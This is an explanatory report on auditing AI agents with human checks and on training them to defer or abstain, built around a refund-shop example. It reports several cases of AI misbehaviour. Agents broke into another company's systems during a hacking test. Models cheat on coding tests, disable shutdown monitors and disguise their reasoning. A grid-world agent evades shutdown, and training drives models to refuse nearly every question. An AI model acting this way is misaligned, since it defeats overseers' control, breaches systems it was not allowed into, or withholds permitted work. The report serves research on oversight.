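Here $m_i$ is the predicted probability that decision i is wrong, and $Y_i$ is 1 if an auditor finds it wrong and 0 if the auditor finds it right. The shop chooses the audit probability $\varphi_i$ in advance, and $R_i$ is 1 if the random draw selects the decision for audit and 0 otherwise. Dividing by $\varphi_i$ makes each audited decision stand in for similar decisions that nobody checked.

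Suppose the shop has five refund decisions. It always audits the one that the judge rates as probably wrong, and it audits each of the others with probability 0.5.

| Decision | Predicted chance of error | Audit probability | Auditor's finding | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1 | 0.5 | Right | 0.1 + (0 − 0.1)/0.5 = −0.1 |
| B | 0.1 | 0.5 | Not audited | 0.1 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.5 | Wrong | 0.2 + (1 − 0.2)/0.5 = 1.8 |
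| D | 0.2 | 0.5 | Not audited | 0.2 |
| E | 0.9 | 1 | Wrong | 0.9 + (1 − 0.9)/1 = 1.0 |

The contributions add up to 3.0, so the estimated error rate is 3.0/5, or 60%. The judge's predictions alone would have given 30%.

If B and D were right, the true rate is 40%, and the estimate is too high this time. If the draw had skipped decision C, C would have contributed 0.2 and the estimate would have been 28%. C's two possible contributions, 1.8 and 0.2, average 1.0, which is its true value. The same holds for every other row, so the estimate averages exactly 40% over all possible draws. With thousands of cases, the random errors from sampling largely cancel out.

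This works however bad the judge is, because the audits cancel its errors on average. But the auditors must be right, and the prediction for a case can't use that case's own audit result. Every case must also have some chance of being audited. If the shop never audits claims that look normal, $\varphi_i$ is zero for them and the correction can't be calculated.

The shop can use its audits more efficiently by giving cases a higher chance of selection when their results are harder to predict. The ideal probability is proportional to $\sqrt{m(1-m)}$, where m is the true chance of an error given what the shop knows beforehand. A case with an even chance of being wrong is then about 3.6 times as likely to be audited as a case with a 2% chance. Taken too far, this approach would rarely catch errors in cases where the shop was confident of the result. A wrong refund that had only a 1% chance of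 selection also counts as roughly 100 errors when it is audited, which makes the estimate jump. Ameur and colleagues therefore set a minimum probability for every case. In their simulations, auditing all cases at the same rate gave a variance only 7.7% above the ideal, so a shop loses little precision by choosing this simpler procedure.

### Judges that err differently on different agents

A tempting shortcut is to measure the judge's error rates once and reuse them. If a judge accepts a share a of good results and a share f of bad ones, and accepts a share q of an agent's results overall, the agent's true success rate is

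$$\frac{q - f}{a - f}$$

The shortcut fails if a or f changes with the agent. Ameur and colleagues analysed AgentRewardBench, a public collection of web-browsing runs with expert labels. Three judges recognised between 84% and 88% of the successful runs in the shortest third, but only 18%, 36% and 48% in the longest third, which included runs that hit a length limit. If an agent succeeded in every long run, the judge with the 36% rate would still report 64% of them as failures. Length may not be the cause, since longer runs differ in other ways too, but an agent that takes more steps would still look worse than it is.

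In a partly simulated comparison of four agents, correcting the judge's scores with its exact average error rates gave success rates with an average error of up to 24.5 points per agent. This method never ranked all four agents correctly in 250 attempts. With random human audits, the average error was below 0.3 points for every agent. In a separate simulation, auditing 12% of cases gave a typical error of about 2 points, while a more detailed correction of the judge, using 4,800 labelled examples, was off by nearly 8 points.

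Li studied what happens when developers upgrade an agent and keep the judge fixed. The main data came from 35 versions of a coding agent on 250 real software problems, where automated tests decide whether a fix works. Three judges read the fixes without seeing the test results. They accepted 66%, 66% and 40% of the typical agent's failed fixes. They were more likely to accept failed fixes from more capable agents, even on the same problems. Acceptance rates were 21 to 26 percentage points higher for the better half of the agents than for the worse half. The same pattern appeared in a second family of coding agents. A stronger agent's mistakes seem to be harder to spot, so a fixed judge may become less reliable as agents improve.

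Calibrating the judge on the previous version made the measured difference between versions less accurate in 59 of 60 comparisons, and the average error rose from 3.8 points to 19.5. Suppose, for example, that the old version succeeds 60% of the time, and the judge accepts 85% of its good fixes and 60% of its bad ones. The judge then accepts 75% of all its fixes, which the formula correctly converts to a 60% success rate. The new version also succeeds 60% of the time, but its bad fixes are more convincing and the judge accepts 70% of them, which raises overall acceptance to 79%. The raw scores therefore show a false gain of 4 points. The formula quadruples this to 16 because it still uses the old acceptance rates for good and bad fixes and divides by the difference between them, 0.25.

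Judging more cases makes the estimate more precise but doesn't remove the judge's bias. Schultzberg gives an example in which the judge is 3 points less likely to recognise good answers from a new version, so a real improvement of 2 points looks like a decline of 0.25 points.

Sometimes a judge and an outcome measure disagree because they measure different things. On the retail tasks in τ-bench, GPT-4o's success rate on the database check was 9 points lower than Claude 3.5 Sonnet's, but one judge, GPT-6 Sol, scored GPT-4o 17.8 points higher. Claude often used a tool and wrote to the customer in the same turn, which the written policy forbade but the database check did not test for. Nearly a third of the judge's explanations for rejecting Claude conversations that passed the database check cited this rule. Whether the judge was wrong depends on whether the business cares about the rule, so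 an audit has to settle that before counting errors.

### How few labels a judge saves

Combining human checks with a judge's predictions gives a correct average, but it may not save much work. Li measured the saving for comparisons between two versions of the coding agent. With 80 tasks labelled by the automated tests and no judge, the 95% interval for the difference was 14.9 points wide on average. Adding the judge narrowed it by about 5%, to 14.2 points.

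The saving depends on ρ, the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the truth. At best, a judge multiplies the effective number of labels by

$$\frac{1}{1-\rho^2}$$

A correlation of 0.9 would make 80 labels as informative as about 420. The median correlation in Li's comparisons was 0.21, and the average multiplier was 1.084, which makes 80 labels worth about 87. Comparing two versions is especially hard for a judge because both succeed or fail on mostly the same tasks, and only the tasks where they differ help show which is better. Estimating a single version's success rate was a little easier, with a multiplier of 1.13.

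A weak judge can even widen the interval. It grew to 19.8 points when Li added the judge's predictions at full strength, as in the five-case example. The 14.2-point interval came from a method that first estimates how useful the predictions are and scales them down accordingly. Choosing more tasks where the judge gave the two versions different verdicts didn't help either, and the interval was 15.0 points. Results were better on AgentRewardBench, where the judges narrowed the interval by 13%.

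These findings fit with those of Ameur and colleagues, whose audited estimates were much better than corrected judge scores. In both cases, most of the accuracy came from labels on randomly chosen cases, although Li's labels came from automated tests, not people. A judge is probably still worth having to find bad refunds quickly, but the shop should budget for nearly as many human checks as it would need without one.

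### Looking at the results before the audit ends

Staff will look at the results every week and act once the numbers seem clear, without waiting for all the checks to finish. An ordinary 95% confidence interval has a 5% chance of missing the true rate at one planned look, and every extra look is another chance to miss it. Ameur and colleagues simulated 200 audits and computed the interval after each of 3,000 cases. The ordinary intervals contained the true rate at every look in only 53.5% of the audits, compared with 99.5% for a type of interval designed for continuous monitoring.

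The replacement works like a series of bets. To test whether the error rate is 1%, the shop starts with an imaginary $1 and stakes half of its money on each check, at odds that are fair if the rate really is 1%. A wrong refund multiplies the money by 1 + 0.5 × 0.99, or 1.495, and a right one multiplies it by 1 − 0.5 × 0.01, or 0.995. Because the bets are fair if the rate is 1%, the chance of ever reaching $20 is then at most 1 in 20, however often anyone looks. Eight wrong refunds in the first 50 checks would bring the money to about $20.22, and the shop could immediately rule out a rate of 1%. The interval consists of all the rates that the bets haven't ruled out. Ameur and colleagues spread the starting money over bets of several sizes in both directions. They use the judge-assisted estimate for each case, so the method also works when staff audit only a sample.

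The resulting interval is wider, and the guarantee holds only if the agent stays fixed and receives independent cases from an unchanging source. A developer who updates an agent every five hours, as Cursor does, would have to restart the audit with each version or accept that it describes a mixture of versions.

*E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2026) applies similar statistics within a single run, so that a judge can stop an agent before it finishes. After each step, the method estimates how much more likely the judge's scores so far would be in a failing run than in a successful one, and it raises an alarm if this ratio passes a threshold. It sets the threshold from the highest ratio reached in each of a set of runs known to have succeeded. At least 59 such runs are needed to guarantee with 95% confidence that no more than 5% of successful runs trigger an alarm, by the same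 arithmetic as for clean audits, since 0.95⁵⁹ is just under 0.05. The guarantee limits only false alarms, and it requires new runs to resemble the labelled ones. How many failing runs the method catches depends on how good the judge is.

### The people who check

At $10 per review, the figure used earlier for the shop, 300 checks cost $3,000 and 3,000 cost $30,000. *The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* (Kong, Tan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Netflix uses language models to write short explanations of why it recommends a title. During live tests, LLM judges assessed hundreds of thousands of explanations a week, and trained people rated about 300 a week to check whether the judges had drifted from human opinion. At that rate, a team would need ten weeks to have a 95% chance of seeing a one-in-a-thousand failure, provided that the sample was random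 and nothing changed in the meantime.

Netflix also keeps a set of labelled examples for improving its judges. The set began with roughly 900 examples, about 54% of them failures. The team included far more failures than occur in practice because a judge can't learn to catch failures from a handful of examples. Kong and colleagues point out that results on this set measure how well judges agree with people, not how often live explanations fail. The shop would likewise need to distinguish a collection of instructive bad refunds from a random sample of all refunds.

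Auditors also need information specific to the case they are checking. Luo and Gao give the example of an agent that promises delivery within three days. The promise may be true for one business and false for another, so an auditor can't check it without the delivery terms of the business concerned. Staff who audit refunds need the rules and the courier's record as they stood on the day of the decision, or they may blame the agent for something it couldn't have known.

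Even experts disagree. Two experts who labelled the same 84 runs in AgentRewardBench agreed on 89.3% of them. Agreement isn't proof of accuracy either. If 5% of refunds are wrong and two tired auditors approve everything, they agree every time and catch nothing. Luo and Gao observe that agreement among raters can fall while their labels improve, because they have started to notice problems they used to miss. They recommend measuring raters against a separate, more careful review, using the share of real problems that the raters catch minus the share of good cases that they wrongly flag. Suppose the shop's auditors catch 70% of wrong refunds and flag 2% of right ones. This measure is then 0.68, and the error rate they report is

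$$0.02 + 0.68\,p$$

where p is the true rate. If p is 1%, they report about 2.7%, and nearly three-quarters of the refunds they flag are fine. Missed errors also weaken a clean audit. With auditors who catch only 70% of wrong refunds, 300 clean checks bound the error rate at 1.4% instead of 1%, and it takes about 430 to get back to 1%.

The shop can estimate these rates by having a senior colleague recheck a random sample of the audit, including refunds that the first auditor approved. Cases where the auditor and the judge disagree deserve extra attention. Li gave another model, GPT-5.5, the official solutions and had it review some of the coding agents' test results. It disputed about 3% of the results where the tests and the judges agreed, but 23% of the test failures that most judges had accepted and 49% of the test passes that most had rejected. GPT-5.5 may have been wrong in some of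 these cases, but the difference suggests that labels are most doubtful where tests and judges disagree. At Meta, such disagreements can lead to a corrected label, a clearer guideline or a better judge. Luo and Gao report that human reviewers and judges both improved over repeated audits, and that the two together did better than either alone, but the study had no control group to show that the audits caused the improvement.

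## How can deferral be trained?

Once audits have shown which refunds the agent got wrong, the shop can train it to hand over similar claims. Some theoretical agents consult a mentor because their algorithm includes a rule for when to ask, but a language model has to learn this from a reward. Most experiments so far have taught models to answer "I don't know" to factual questions. The same reward arithmetic applies to deferring, but it often fails to predict how trained models behave.

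### A reward for holding back

The simplest reward is +1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −k for a wrong answer. A model that is right with probability p earns p − k(1 − p) on average by answering, which is more than 0 when

$$p > \frac{k}{1+k}$$

The model should answer when it is more than 50% sure if k = 1, and more than 95% sure if k = 19. The shop can work out k from its costs, which were $10 for a review and $200 for a wrong decision. Adding $10 to every outcome doesn't change which choice is best, and it makes a right decision worth $10, deferring worth $0 and a wrong decision worth −$190. Dividing by ten gives +1, 0 and −19, so k = 19 and the cutoff is 95%, as before.

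Developers can also fix the penalty at −1 and vary the reward r for abstaining, which puts the cutoff at (1 + r)/2. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility* (Jha, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) tested this with two small models, Granite (2 billion parameters) and Qwen (4 billion), on multiple-choice medical questions that included an "I don't know" option.

| Reward for abstaining | Cutoff in theory | Granite abstained | Granite was right | Qwen abstained | Qwen was right |
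|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 0% | 49% | 0% | 61% |
| −0.25 | 37.5% | 7% | 46% | 7% | 60% |
| 0 | 50% | 78% | 15% | 16% | 56% |
| 0.3 | 65% | 100% | 0% | 41% | 48% |

Granite's low accuracy before training may explain its sudden change. It got 46.8% of the questions right, so answering everything earned about −0.06 per question. That is better than a reward of −0.25 for abstaining but worse than 0. Qwen started at 67.5%, so answering everything earned 0.35, more than any of the rewards for abstaining. Granite would presumably have scored higher by answering only the questions it knew, but it abstained on those too. The test set had only about 100 questions, so differences of a few points mean little.

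### How training collapses into silence

Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *KARL*, call this outcome the "abstention trap". They trained Llama 3.1-8B on factual questions with rewards of +1 for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer. When they updated the model on batches of 64 questions, it soon abstained on everything. Their training method samples a group of responses to each question and reinforces the ones that score above the group's average. Early in training, many groups contained only wrong answers and abstentions. Abstaining always scores above the average in such a group, so the model learned to abstain before it had learned to answer better. Once every response in a group was an abstention, all the scores were equal and the model had nothing left to learn from.

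Even a tiny reward for refusing can teach an agent to refuse almost every question. *To Answer or to Abstain* (Zhang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) trained an agent that searches Wikipedia, with rewards of 1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one and 0.05 for refusing. In theory the agent should refuse only when it has less than a 5% chance of being right, but it refused 99.9% of questions. The same training with no reward for refusing produced an agent that got 49.3% right. An agent can refuse without any skill, but it rarely succeeds at a search over several steps until it has practised. An agent first trained on examples of good searches refused only 24% of questions, even with a reward of 0.2 for refusing.

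Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, explain how a model can stop answering questions it knows well. Suppose it answers a question with probability a, which depends on an adjustable number v (a = 0.5 when v = 0, and a approaches 0 as v falls). If its answer would be right with probability q, training changes v in proportion to

$$a(1-a)\,\big[(1+k)\,q - k - \beta\,(v - v_0)\big]$$

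Here (1 + k)q − k is the average score for answering. The last term comes from the KL penalty, which pulls v back towards its starting value v₀ with strength β. The collapse then happens as follows:

1. The training questions are hard enough that answering all of them loses score on average. In one simulation, the model has a 90% chance of being right on half the questions and a 20% chance on the rest, with k = 4.5. Answering earns 0.45 on an easy question and −3.4 on a hard one.
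2. The model uses some of the same parameters to decide whether to answer every question, so learning to skip the hard ones also makes it skip easy ones.
3. As a falls, so does a(1 − a), from 0.25 at a = 0.5 to about 0.001 at a = 0.001. The model now almost never answers an easy question, so it almost never finds out that answering would have paid.
4. The KL penalty should pull the model back, but the same shrinking factor multiplies it.
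5. The average reward rises from a loss towards 0, so the training curve looks like progress.

If the model had a separate v for every question, it would learn to answer the easy ones and skip the rest. Che and colleagues prove this, then show that real models can stop answering even the questions they know. On 500 trivia questions that Qwen2.5-1.5B knew well, its median probability of answering fell from essentially 100% to below 1% within ten training steps, in all three runs. When forced to answer, it was still right 94% to 97% of the time. In a control that removed the reward signal from the hard questions, the model kept answering the easy ones. A 7-billion-parameter model collapsed just as fast in a single run and answered almost nothing for about 6,000 steps before it began to answer again.

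Training on groups of responses can also change the cutoff. Many developers subtract the group's average reward from each response's reward, then divide by the group's standard deviation. Suppose seven of eight responses abstain and one answers. With k = 19, a right answer's reward of +1 is 2.65 standard deviations above the average, and a wrong answer's reward of −19 is 2.65 below. The division cancels out the size of the penalty, so once answers are rare, the model learns to answer whenever it is more than 50% sure, whatever k is. A refund agent trained this way could learn to settle claims at 60% confidence when the shop wanted 95%.

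Other teams have trained models to abstain without a complete collapse. Che and colleagues point out that two of the published successes used k = 1, where 50% is the intended cutoff anyway. They add that the training questions in those studies may have been easy enough that answering earned more reward on average than abstaining.

### Making the reward depend on the question

In KARL, Gao and colleagues' remedy is to check whether any response in the group is right. If so, a right answer earns +1, and both wrong answers and abstentions earn −1. If none is right, abstaining earns +1 and a wrong answer −1. In the first stage of training, half of the questions use a plain reward of 1 for right answers and 0 for everything else, so that groups with no right answer don't push the model towards silence. Results for Llama 3.1-8B on the test questions were:

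| Training | Right | Abstained | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.7% | 6.0% | 55.3% |
| Reward for right answers only | 56.3% | 0.0% | 43.7% |
| Fixed +1, 0, −1 | 34.9% | 53.6% | 11.5% |
| KARL | 42.7% | 40.6% | 16.7% |

KARL recovers some of the right answers that the fixed reward loses, but it also produces a few more wrong ones. It would suit the shop badly, because the shop wants its agent to hand over any case it has less than a 95% chance of getting right. If a model gets a question right 20% of the time, a group of eight attempts contains at least one right answer 83% of the time, so KARL would usually punish abstaining on a question that the model usually gets wrong.

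Zhang and colleagues instead estimate the agent's success rate p on each question beforehand and set the reward for refusing to $1 - p^{\gamma}$. They call γ the "courage" factor, and a smaller γ lowers the reward. With γ = 0.2 and p = 0.3, the reward is about 0.21. They also lower the reward when the agent refuses too often overall and raise it when the agent refuses too rarely. For the agent that had been trained on good searches, this method increased the share of its answers that were correct from 55.9% to 66.2%. The agent refused 19% of questions, but the share of all questions it answered correctly fell only from 55.2% to 52.9%.

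*TIAR* (Pan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) leaves the reward unchanged and adjusts how strongly the model learns from each abstention, based on how often the model's other attempts at the same question succeed. This beat the fixed reward on 17 of 31 datasets in a single training run, which is weak evidence.

### Keeping abstention out of training

Che and colleagues propose a more thorough repair. During training the model must answer every question and report its confidence c. Its score is

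$$\alpha Y + 1 - (Y - c)^2$$

where Y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the model is right with probability q, its average score is highest when it reports c = q. Abstaining happens only after release, when a separate rule withholds any answer whose confidence is below the cutoff. The model can't collapse into silence in training because silence isn't one of its options.

The first term gives the model an incentive to answer correctly. Without it, a model that is right 30% of the time and reports a confidence of 0.3 averages 0.79, while one that deliberately gets everything wrong and reports a confidence of 0 scores 1. With α = 2, the first model averages 1.39 and the second still scores 1. Any α above 1 rewards accuracy at every level of ability.

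With this training, the 1.5-billion-parameter model's accuracy rose from 43% to 69%, and the share of questions on which its confidence exceeded the cutoff rose from 47% to about 80%. The experiments used one family of models and short trivia questions that a program could grade. The team read the model's confidence from its internal state, so they didn't test whether a model would learn to state it in words.

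This design also keeps the cutoff outside the model, so the shop can move it without retraining when the cost of a review changes. But someone still has to supply Y. If Y records whether the customer gave five stars, the agent will report high confidence in refunds that break the rules.

### Learning to ask a useful question

An agent can use a confidence score alone to decide when to withhold an answer, but to ask for help it must also work out what it is missing. *HIL-BENCH (Human-in-Loop Benchmark) Do Agents Know When to Ask for Help?* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) tests this with 150 coding and 150 database tasks. People edited each task to create three to five gaps by removing information, making a request ambiguous or adding a contradiction. For example, one database question asks for the number of "quick pit stops" without defining "quick". The agent can ask a simulated colleague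 questions. If a question targets a gap, the colleague supplies the missing fact; otherwise, it replies that the question is irrelevant.

The team compared this with giving the agent all the missing facts at the start. The table shows the share of tasks each model solved at least once in three attempts.

| Model | Database, all facts given | Database, had to ask | Coding, all facts given | Coding, had to ask |
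|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0% | 5.3% | 67.3% | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 17.3% | 67.3% | 1.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 35.3% | 84.7% | 5.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.3% | 69.1% | 9.4% |

GPT-5.5, a later model, solved 27% of the database tasks and 32% of the coding tasks when it had to ask. An agent has to close every gap to solve a task, so these scores give no credit for closing only some of them. Opus 4.6 scored 39.3% on the database tasks but asked about 61% of the gaps in them. In the coding tasks, it asked about only 35% of the gaps.

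The models failed in different ways. The two GPT models in the table asked fewer than two questions per task on average and built their work on wrong assumptions. Gemini asked 6.6 questions per database task, but only about a third were relevant. Opus 4.6 sometimes wrote in its reasoning that it was stuck, then submitted an answer anyway. Noticing a problem and acting on it seem to be separate skills, as they were for the agents that carried on after a tool warned them. Agents also had to start work before they could tell what to ask. When Opus 4.6 had the description of a database task but no access to the database, it asked about 11% of the gaps.

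Trinh and colleagues measure the quality of questions with Ask-F1, which combines precision (the share of questions that target a gap) and recall (the share of gaps that the agent asks about):

$$\text{Ask-F1} = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

An agent that asks 50 questions and finds four of five gaps has 80% recall but only 8% precision, so it scores only 14.5%.

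The training used a simpler reward. The agent earned 0.3 for each question that asked about a gap, lost 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated one, and at the end received a reward equal to the share of gaps it had found. Qwen3 32B trained on 120 tasks of one kind and was tested on 30 unseen tasks of each kind. Both its questions and its success rate improved. Training on database tasks also improved its questions on coding tasks, and vice versa, though these gains were smaller. This suggests that the model learned something general about noticing gaps, but 30 tasks is a small test, and the same people and methods had produced the gaps in both kinds of task.

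The training reward discourages useless questions less than it appears to. In a task with four gaps, a question that finds a new one earns 0.3, plus 0.25 for increasing the share of gaps found. Asking therefore raises the expected reward whenever the chance of finding a new gap is above about 15%. That threshold is reasonable when a program answers for free, but a business that pays $10 per question would want a larger penalty for useless ones.

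### When the reward for deferring is wrong

Trinh and colleagues could tell which questions were useful because people had created the gaps and listed them. A deployed refund agent has no such list, so any reward for asking is another proxy reward. Cursor's coding model learned to avoid risky edits by asking clarifying questions. An agent rewarded for expressing doubt could likewise learn to express it about claims it could easily settle.

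One remedy is to give no reward for deferring. The shop can charge the agent $10 for each claim it hands over and $200 for each decision that an outcome audit later finds wrong, so the agent loses money when it defers needlessly. This is equivalent to the +1, 0, −19 reward, with the auditor's finding in place of the customer's star rating, so it carries the same risk of collapse. The penalty is also noisy. If staff audit a random 5% of decisions, the shop has to charge $4,000 for each error they find to keep the average penalty at $200 per error. If the auditors miss 30% of wrong refunds, that average drops to $140, and the agent's best confidence cutoff for deciding a claim itself falls from 95% to about 93%.

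The shop could avoid the collapse by using the audits to score confidence reports instead, which would also penalize false doubt. An agent that is right 99% of the time but reports 60% loses (0.99 − 0.60)², or about 0.15, per claim on average. Staff decide every claim the agent hands over, so the shop can also compare their decisions with what the agent would have done. But the results arrive at least a week late, and an agent could learn to exploit whatever the auditors overlook.

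### Paying for honest reports of failure

Some tasks can't be done, and an agent that gets no reward for saying so has a reason to cheat. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a hacking test broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, to look for solutions. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on their message board. *Fixed or just hidden?* (Hochberg, 2026) describes the incident and OpenAI's response, which includes rewarding models for correctly identifying a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping safely.

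Hochberg models an agent that can work honestly, cheat openly, cheat in a hidden way or report that the task is impossible. Let w be the agent's probability that the task really is impossible. Honest work succeeds only on a possible task, where it earns 1 minus an effort cost e. A report earns r, but the developer checks a random share σ of reports and pays nothing for false ones. The average payoffs are

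$$\text{honest work: } (1-w)(1-e) \qquad \text{report: } r\,[1 - \sigma(1-w)]$$

Hidden cheating earns 1, minus its costs and the chance that a monitor catches it and cancels the reward. Suppose hidden cheating is worth 0.8 on average, effort costs 0.1 and a report pays 1. The agent's best choice then depends on how many reports the developer checks:

| Reports checked | Task is certainly possible | 30% chance it is impossible | 80% chance it is impossible |
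|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Report | Report | Report |
| 22.5% | Honest work | Report | Report |
| 50% | Honest work | Hidden cheating | Report |

With too few checks, the agent reports every task as impossible. With too many, it cheats on tasks it is unsure about, because an honest but mistaken report is likely to earn nothing. In this example, only a check rate of 22.5% removes hidden cheating without prompting too many reports of impossibility, and even then the agent gives up on tasks that have a 70% chance of being possible. Developers can't calculate the right rate from their monitor's results, because the rate depends on how much cheating the monitor misses.

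The order of training also matters in Hochberg's simulations. When the reward for reports and the penalty were introduced together after a network had already learned to cheat, reports often failed to replace hidden cheating by the end of training. With Adam, a widely used training algorithm, they failed in every run. Rewarding reports from the start prevented this in nearly all runs. Hochberg hasn't tested the idea by training real language models, so the table is better evidence that the rate of checking matters than of what the rate should be.

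In the shop's case, the agent could report that the records are insufficient to settle a claim. Staff would check a sample of these reports to see whether the agent had just skipped a lookup. These reports would help with the courier's missing records but not with refunds that break the rules, because the agent can complete those without trouble.

### Making correction free for the agent

An agent can also avoid correction or seek it out. Hudson (2026), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, describes an agent that has to cross a tile where a shutdown order may arrive. A button off to one side disables the order. If the developer punishes the agent for refusing the order, it takes a detour to press the button. If the developer rewards it for obeying, it stays near the tile to attract more orders.

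Hudson's solution changes the agent's goal. It gives the agent a free way to refuse any correction, then rewards each action as if the agent had refused, even when it accepts. A small bonus δ for accepting breaks the tie. If Q(s, a, refuse) is the long-run value of action a in situation s under the original goal when the agent refuses corrections, the new reward is

$$R(s,a) = Q(s, a, \text{refuse}) + \begin{cases} \delta & \text{if the agent accepts corrections} \\ 0 & \text{if it refuses} \end{cases}$$

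The agent receives this reward when it chooses the action, before anything happens, and cares only about the current choice. Suppose going straight to the target is worth 10, pressing the button first is worth 9 because it takes longer, and going straight while accepting shutdown is worth 5. With δ = 0.1, the values become:

| Action | Original goal | New goal |
|---|---|---|
| Go straight, refuse shutdown | 10 | 10 |
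| Go straight, accept shutdown | 5 | 10.1 |
| Press the button first, refuse | 9 | 9 |
| Press the button first, accept | 9 | 9.1 |

The best action is now to go straight and accept shutdown. The agent gains nothing by provoking a correction, because it earns the bonus for being willing to accept one, even if none arrives. Hudson proves that the new version of nearly any goal leads to the same actions as the original until someone sends a correction, apart from the choice to accept it. However, the new goal doesn't discourage the agent from blocking corrections when it can do so without giving anything up.

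In a small grid world like this example, agents trained with the new goal usually behaved as intended, while agents trained in other ways almost never did. In another grid world, agents earned reward for picking fruit, and picking unripe fruit under supervision triggered a correction. Adding a large reward for accepting corrections worked nearly as well as Hudson's method overall, but agents trained this way often ignored ripe fruit beside them and went looking for supervised fruit to get corrected.

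Hudson also tried the idea on three language models by describing the new goal in their instructions, without training. Hudson gave the models coding tests that they could pass only by cheating and told them that a monitor would shut them down if it detected a plan to cheat. When the models could disable the monitor, they did so 73% of the time. With the new goal, this fell to 1%, and attempts to disguise their reasoning fell from 17% to 0.1%. But they still cheated 92% of the time, compared with 87% without it.

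A refund agent with this goal would have no reason to hide refunds outside the rules, and it would stop paying them if a manager told it to, but it wouldn't ask before paying them. Of these methods, only scoring the agent's confidence against audits could teach it to recognise those refunds as doubtful.

### Written guidance

Developers also write down how their models should behave. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls the Model Spec the company's formal framework for model behaviour. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (October 2026) explains a revision of it. Under the revision, models should serve what people value, subject to human oversight, and treat instructions as usually the clearest signal of what people value. A refund agent that followed this would put the shop's written rules ahead of its trained habit of pleasing customers.

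It could do so only where it noticed that the two conflict. Developers who train a model to follow such a document also have to grade whether it did. A grader that too readily rewards expressions of caution would teach the agent to sound cautious while it pays the same refunds.

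## How can anyone verify that an agent will defer when it should?

An agent can learn to sound cautious and still pay refunds it should defer on, so a test has to measure what the agent does. It should measure both the detection rate, which is the share of faulty-reward cases in which the agent defers, and the false-alarm rate, which is the share of correct-reward cases in which it defers. Ordinary accuracy tests measure neither, because they grade an agent's answers and not its choice of when to answer.

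### Most deferrals will be unnecessary

Suppose the refund agent handles 10,000 claims, and its reward favours the wrong decision on 1% of them. The agent defers on 80% of those claims and on 5% of the rest:

| | Agent defers | Agent acts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward is wrong | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Reward is right | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
| Total | 575 | 9,425 | 10,000 |

Only 80 of the 575 deferrals, or 14%, are warranted. Sound claims so outnumber unsound ones that even a small false-alarm rate produces most of the deferrals. For half of the deferrals to be warranted at the same detection rate, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.8%.

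Ranking agents by accuracy alone would put them in the wrong order. This agent chooses correctly between acting and deferring on 94.85% of claims, while an agent that never defers chooses correctly on 99% but misses every failure.

Deferring can still save money when only 14% of deferrals are warranted. If each review costs $10, each wrong decision costs $200 and the reviewer is never wrong, the 575 reviews cost $5,750 and prevent $16,000 in losses. But a reviewer who sees six sound claims for every faulty one may stop reading carefully. If the reviewer catches fewer than about 36% of the faulty claims, the reviews cost more than they save.

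### Planting errors

The detection rate is hard to measure on live claims. Staff decide the 575 deferred claims, so the shop finds out about the 80 failures among them. To find the other 20, it has to audit claims that the agent settled itself. A random sample of 300 of those would probably contain no failures. From that result, the shop could conclude with 95% confidence only that the agent missed at most 94 failures, so the detection rate could be anywhere from 46% to 100%.

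Testers can get round this by planting errors. The shop's developers could train two copies of the agent, one on sound ratings and one on ratings that wrongly favour refunds for gift cards, then give both the same gift-card claims. The first copy should settle them and the second should defer. Because the claims are identical, any difference comes from the planted error or from chance differences between the training runs. With 400 claims, the testers could measure an 80% detection rate to within about 4 points. If the second copy pays as confidently as the first, the shop needs audits to catch this kind of error.

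Three studies have used part of this design, but none tests whether an agent defers because its reward is faulty. AgentAbstain, with its paired tasks, and HiL-Bench, with its incomplete ones, planted faults in the tasks but left the reward unchanged. Mishra and colleagues planted a flaw in training by making the right answer always A, but they measured accuracy, not whether the models would hand a question over.

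Tests with planted reward faults make deferral look more precise than it will be in use, because faults are more common in the tests. Suppose an agent defers on 80% of claims with a faulty reward and 5% of the rest. If half the claims in a test have a faulty reward, 94% of the agent's deferrals are warranted. If only 1% of claims in use do, that falls to 14%. Testers should therefore report the two deferral rates separately and combine them with the reward failure rate from a random audit to estimate what share of deferrals will be warranted in use.

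### Holding out whole kinds of failure

Plaut cites a study of neural networks that learned to detect pneumonia from one hospital's X-rays. They did worse on X-rays from other hospitals than on unseen X-rays from the original one. A test on randomly held-out X-rays from the first hospital would have missed the problem.

A test of deferral can go wrong in the same way. If the shop tunes its agent's threshold on software subscriptions and then tests it on more subscriptions, the result applies only to subscriptions. The shop should leave out each kind of failure in turn, tune on the others, and test on the one it left out. Suppose the agent detects 95% of failures when the kind left out is subscriptions, 90% when it is faulty courier records, and 10% when it is a changed refund window. The average is 65%, but the 10% better shows how badly the agent might do on the next kind of failure.

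The evidence on whether deferral carries over to new kinds of failure is mixed. In HiL-Bench, some of what a model learned about asking carried over to another kind of task. But after the CoinRun results, Plaut suggests that established methods for detecting unfamiliar inputs may not generalise to agents that have learned the wrong goal.

### Comparing with chance and checking the helper

An agent that deferred at random on 575 of the 10,000 claims would catch about 6 of the 100 failures. The refund agent catches 80, so it chooses cases far better than chance. The effect of this choice on final results can be much smaller, because a strong helper improves whatever it receives. In ALFWorld, for example, letting GPT-5.2 take over steps chosen by uncertainty scored only a few points higher than letting it take over random steps.

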